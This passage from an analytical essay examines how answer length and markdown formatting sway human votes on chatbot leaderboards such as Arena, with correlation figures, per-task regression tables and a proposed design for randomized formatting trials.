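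Neither adjustment in the table matches Arena's, because the first leaves out length and the second adds readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. An adjustment for only length and markdown might do better or worse than both. The comparison with the Epoch index also lacks GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it doesn't test the most striking moves on the live French leaderboard.

The same researchers compared the French rankings with Arena's. Adjusting for formatting raised the correlation with Arena's style-controlled ranking from 0.768 to 0.808, and with its plain ranking from 0.792 to 0.800. Both changes are within the margin of error. If they are real, controlling for formatting made the French rankings more like Arena's and less like exam results. This is a guess, but national or individual formatting habits may add differences that the adjustment removes.

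In *RSI Arena*, style control made almost no difference to how well human ratings agreed with benchmarks. The study compared ten models that AI agents had trained from the same base model. The models' median progress on 12 benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings before style control and 0.72 after it. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.65 could be chance, so the study couldn't have detected a modest change.

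Individual benchmarks varied much more than that. The rank correlation with the unadjusted human ratings was 0.95 for WildBench, where a language model rates chat answers, 0.77 for GPQA, and 0.10 for the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. The result of such a comparison therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes.

Tests with right answers can also be sensitive to style, because a low score can reflect a formatting habit that affects only the automated grading. GPQA Diamond, as run in RSI Arena, required a final line in a fixed format. One model omitted that line from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3. Voters who read the answers might have found correct reasoning in some of them.

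*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) correlated benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking, then with the plain one, and found a similar trend. Its aim was to compare the benchmarks, though, and their order could stay the same even if they all agreed slightly better with one of the rankings. SOS-Bench, which Feuer and colleagues built from tests with known answers, would suit comparing the two rankings, but they compared it with LLM-judged scores that had no style control.

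Arena has released its leaderboard history, so anyone could now run the missing test on Arena's own rankings by matching the models in that history with published test results. The analysis should report an interval for the difference between the two correlations. With a hundred or more models, the analysis would be considerably more precise than the French one.

### One coefficient for every kind of prompt

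Arena's regression assumes that length and formatting have the same effect whatever the visitor asks. The 140,000 battles that Arena released in 2025 would be good data for testing this. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) counts 135,634 votes in the public file, covering 53 models and 126 language labels. That study keeps only 16 models so that each pair has enough votes, and it examines whether preferences between models depend on the prompt, not whether the effects of length and formatting do.

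Estimating a style coefficient takes less data than comparing two particular models, because every battle contributes to the estimate. About a third of the prompts in the release are hard, which gives about 45,000 votes. The length coefficient for hard prompts alone would have a standard error of about 0.01 by the earlier rule of thumb, 2/√n. That is small enough to clearly detect a difference as large as the one *Search Arena* found for factual lookups.

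Arena charted the coefficients by category when it released the data, but no outside re-analysis seems to have estimated them by prompt type. Other work has used the votes for different purposes. *BiasReducer* (2026), for instance, takes 1,000 battles in which voters rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other answer and had at least as much markdown. These battles are a good test of whether a reward model favors length, but they can't show how often voters reject a longer answer, because the researchers selected them by the outcome of the vote.

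In a personal blog post, Liu (2026) tried to predict the winners in the released battles from 11 style features. Given a random win and a random loss, his model ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, or 58.5% when the two language models had similar overall win rates. His conclusion that formatting decides close contests goes too far, because two models with equal records can still give answers of unequal quality to a particular prompt, and a longer answer may be the better one. He also didn't estimate the effects by prompt type.

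*What Wins a Vote?* fits separate regressions to the French data for different tasks. The next table gives the change in the odds of winning for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. An asterisk marks estimates whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Bold | Headers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | +7.3%* | +14.4%* |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | +9.6%* | +3.8% |
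| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +6.3% | +2.5% |
| Making a list or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.9%* | −3.3% |
| Summarizing | 2,943 | +34.7%* | +10.2% | +2.0% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −0.7% | −1.6% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +3.0% | +12.1% |

Bold text seems to help with most tasks, but perhaps not with translation, where there is little reason to emphasize anything. Lists clearly help only with explanations. The keyword sorting behind these groups is rough. The regressions also leave out length, so some of the differences between tasks may reflect how much voters wanted a long answer.

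The effect of bold also varied by subject. It was positive in all 14 subjects with enough votes, ranging from 15% higher odds for education to 64% for politics and government. On the Arena scale, these effects are about 24 and 86 points per unit, compared with 35 for all subjects together. The extremes are partly noise, because the smaller subjects have wide intervals.

Style effects also varied with the number of questions in a conversation. In the regression with all features, one unit of bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single question but only 3.1% after several. For response length, the figures were 10.9% and 7.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may rely less on layout once they have seen more of each model, but those who continue a conversation may also be asking for different things.

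According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of making reward models less dependent on answer length. Both methods lowered the models' overall accuracy at predicting human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer answer. A correction that suits the average prompt can therefore do harm when a request calls for detail.

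A single coefficient is still defensible for the overall ranking, because its errors on different kinds of prompt roughly cancel if a model is equally wordy on all of them, though not if it writes at length only when the task calls for it, as a good model arguably should. A single coefficient is harder to defend in a ranking for one category, unless Arena fits it to that category's votes.

To relax the assumption that style has the same effect for every type of prompt, Arena could add columns that multiply each style difference by prompt type. Arena has so many votes that the extra coefficients would reduce precision only slightly. The assumption that the features' effects add up looks safer. *What Wins a Vote?* tested all ten pairs of its five formatting features and found no significant interactions after correcting for the number of tests.

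### The randomized trials promised in 2024

No trial of the kind that Li and colleagues announced in August 2024 appears to have been published by October 2026. *What Wins a Vote?*, dated 30 September 2026, still calls for a randomized experiment, which could test one of the paper's predictions. If headings and bold text work by guiding the reader's eye, then adding or removing them should change votes more after one question than after several. The paper also suggests recording how long consenting visitors look at each answer and how far they scroll.

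Formatting would be fairly easy to test on Arena, because the website could remove heading and bold formatting from some randomly chosen answers without changing the words. The test should use ordinary battles between two models, since comparing two versions of one answer would exaggerate the effect of formatting.

The 2024 coefficients give an idea of how many votes a trial would need. Suppose the models are evenly matched and the site adds one unit of some feature to one answer in half of the battles. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the trial would need roughly the following numbers of decisive votes.

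| Feature changed by one unit | Expected win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2% | 2,000 |
| Lists, headers and bold together | 51.8% | 23,000 |
| Lists alone | 50.8% | 130,000 |

A trial that varied only lists would need about as many votes as the entire 2025 release contains. Switching all formatting on or off together would need far fewer, and the public file shows that Arena can collect that many within a few weeks.

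Testing length takes the fewest votes, but length is the hardest feature to vary on its own because every cut removes some content. A trial could delete only greetings, restatements of the question and closing offers of help, after human readers had confirmed that nothing useful was lost. That would measure how much voters like such padding, but not how much they value an extra example or step, which the length coefficient in Arena's regression also covers.
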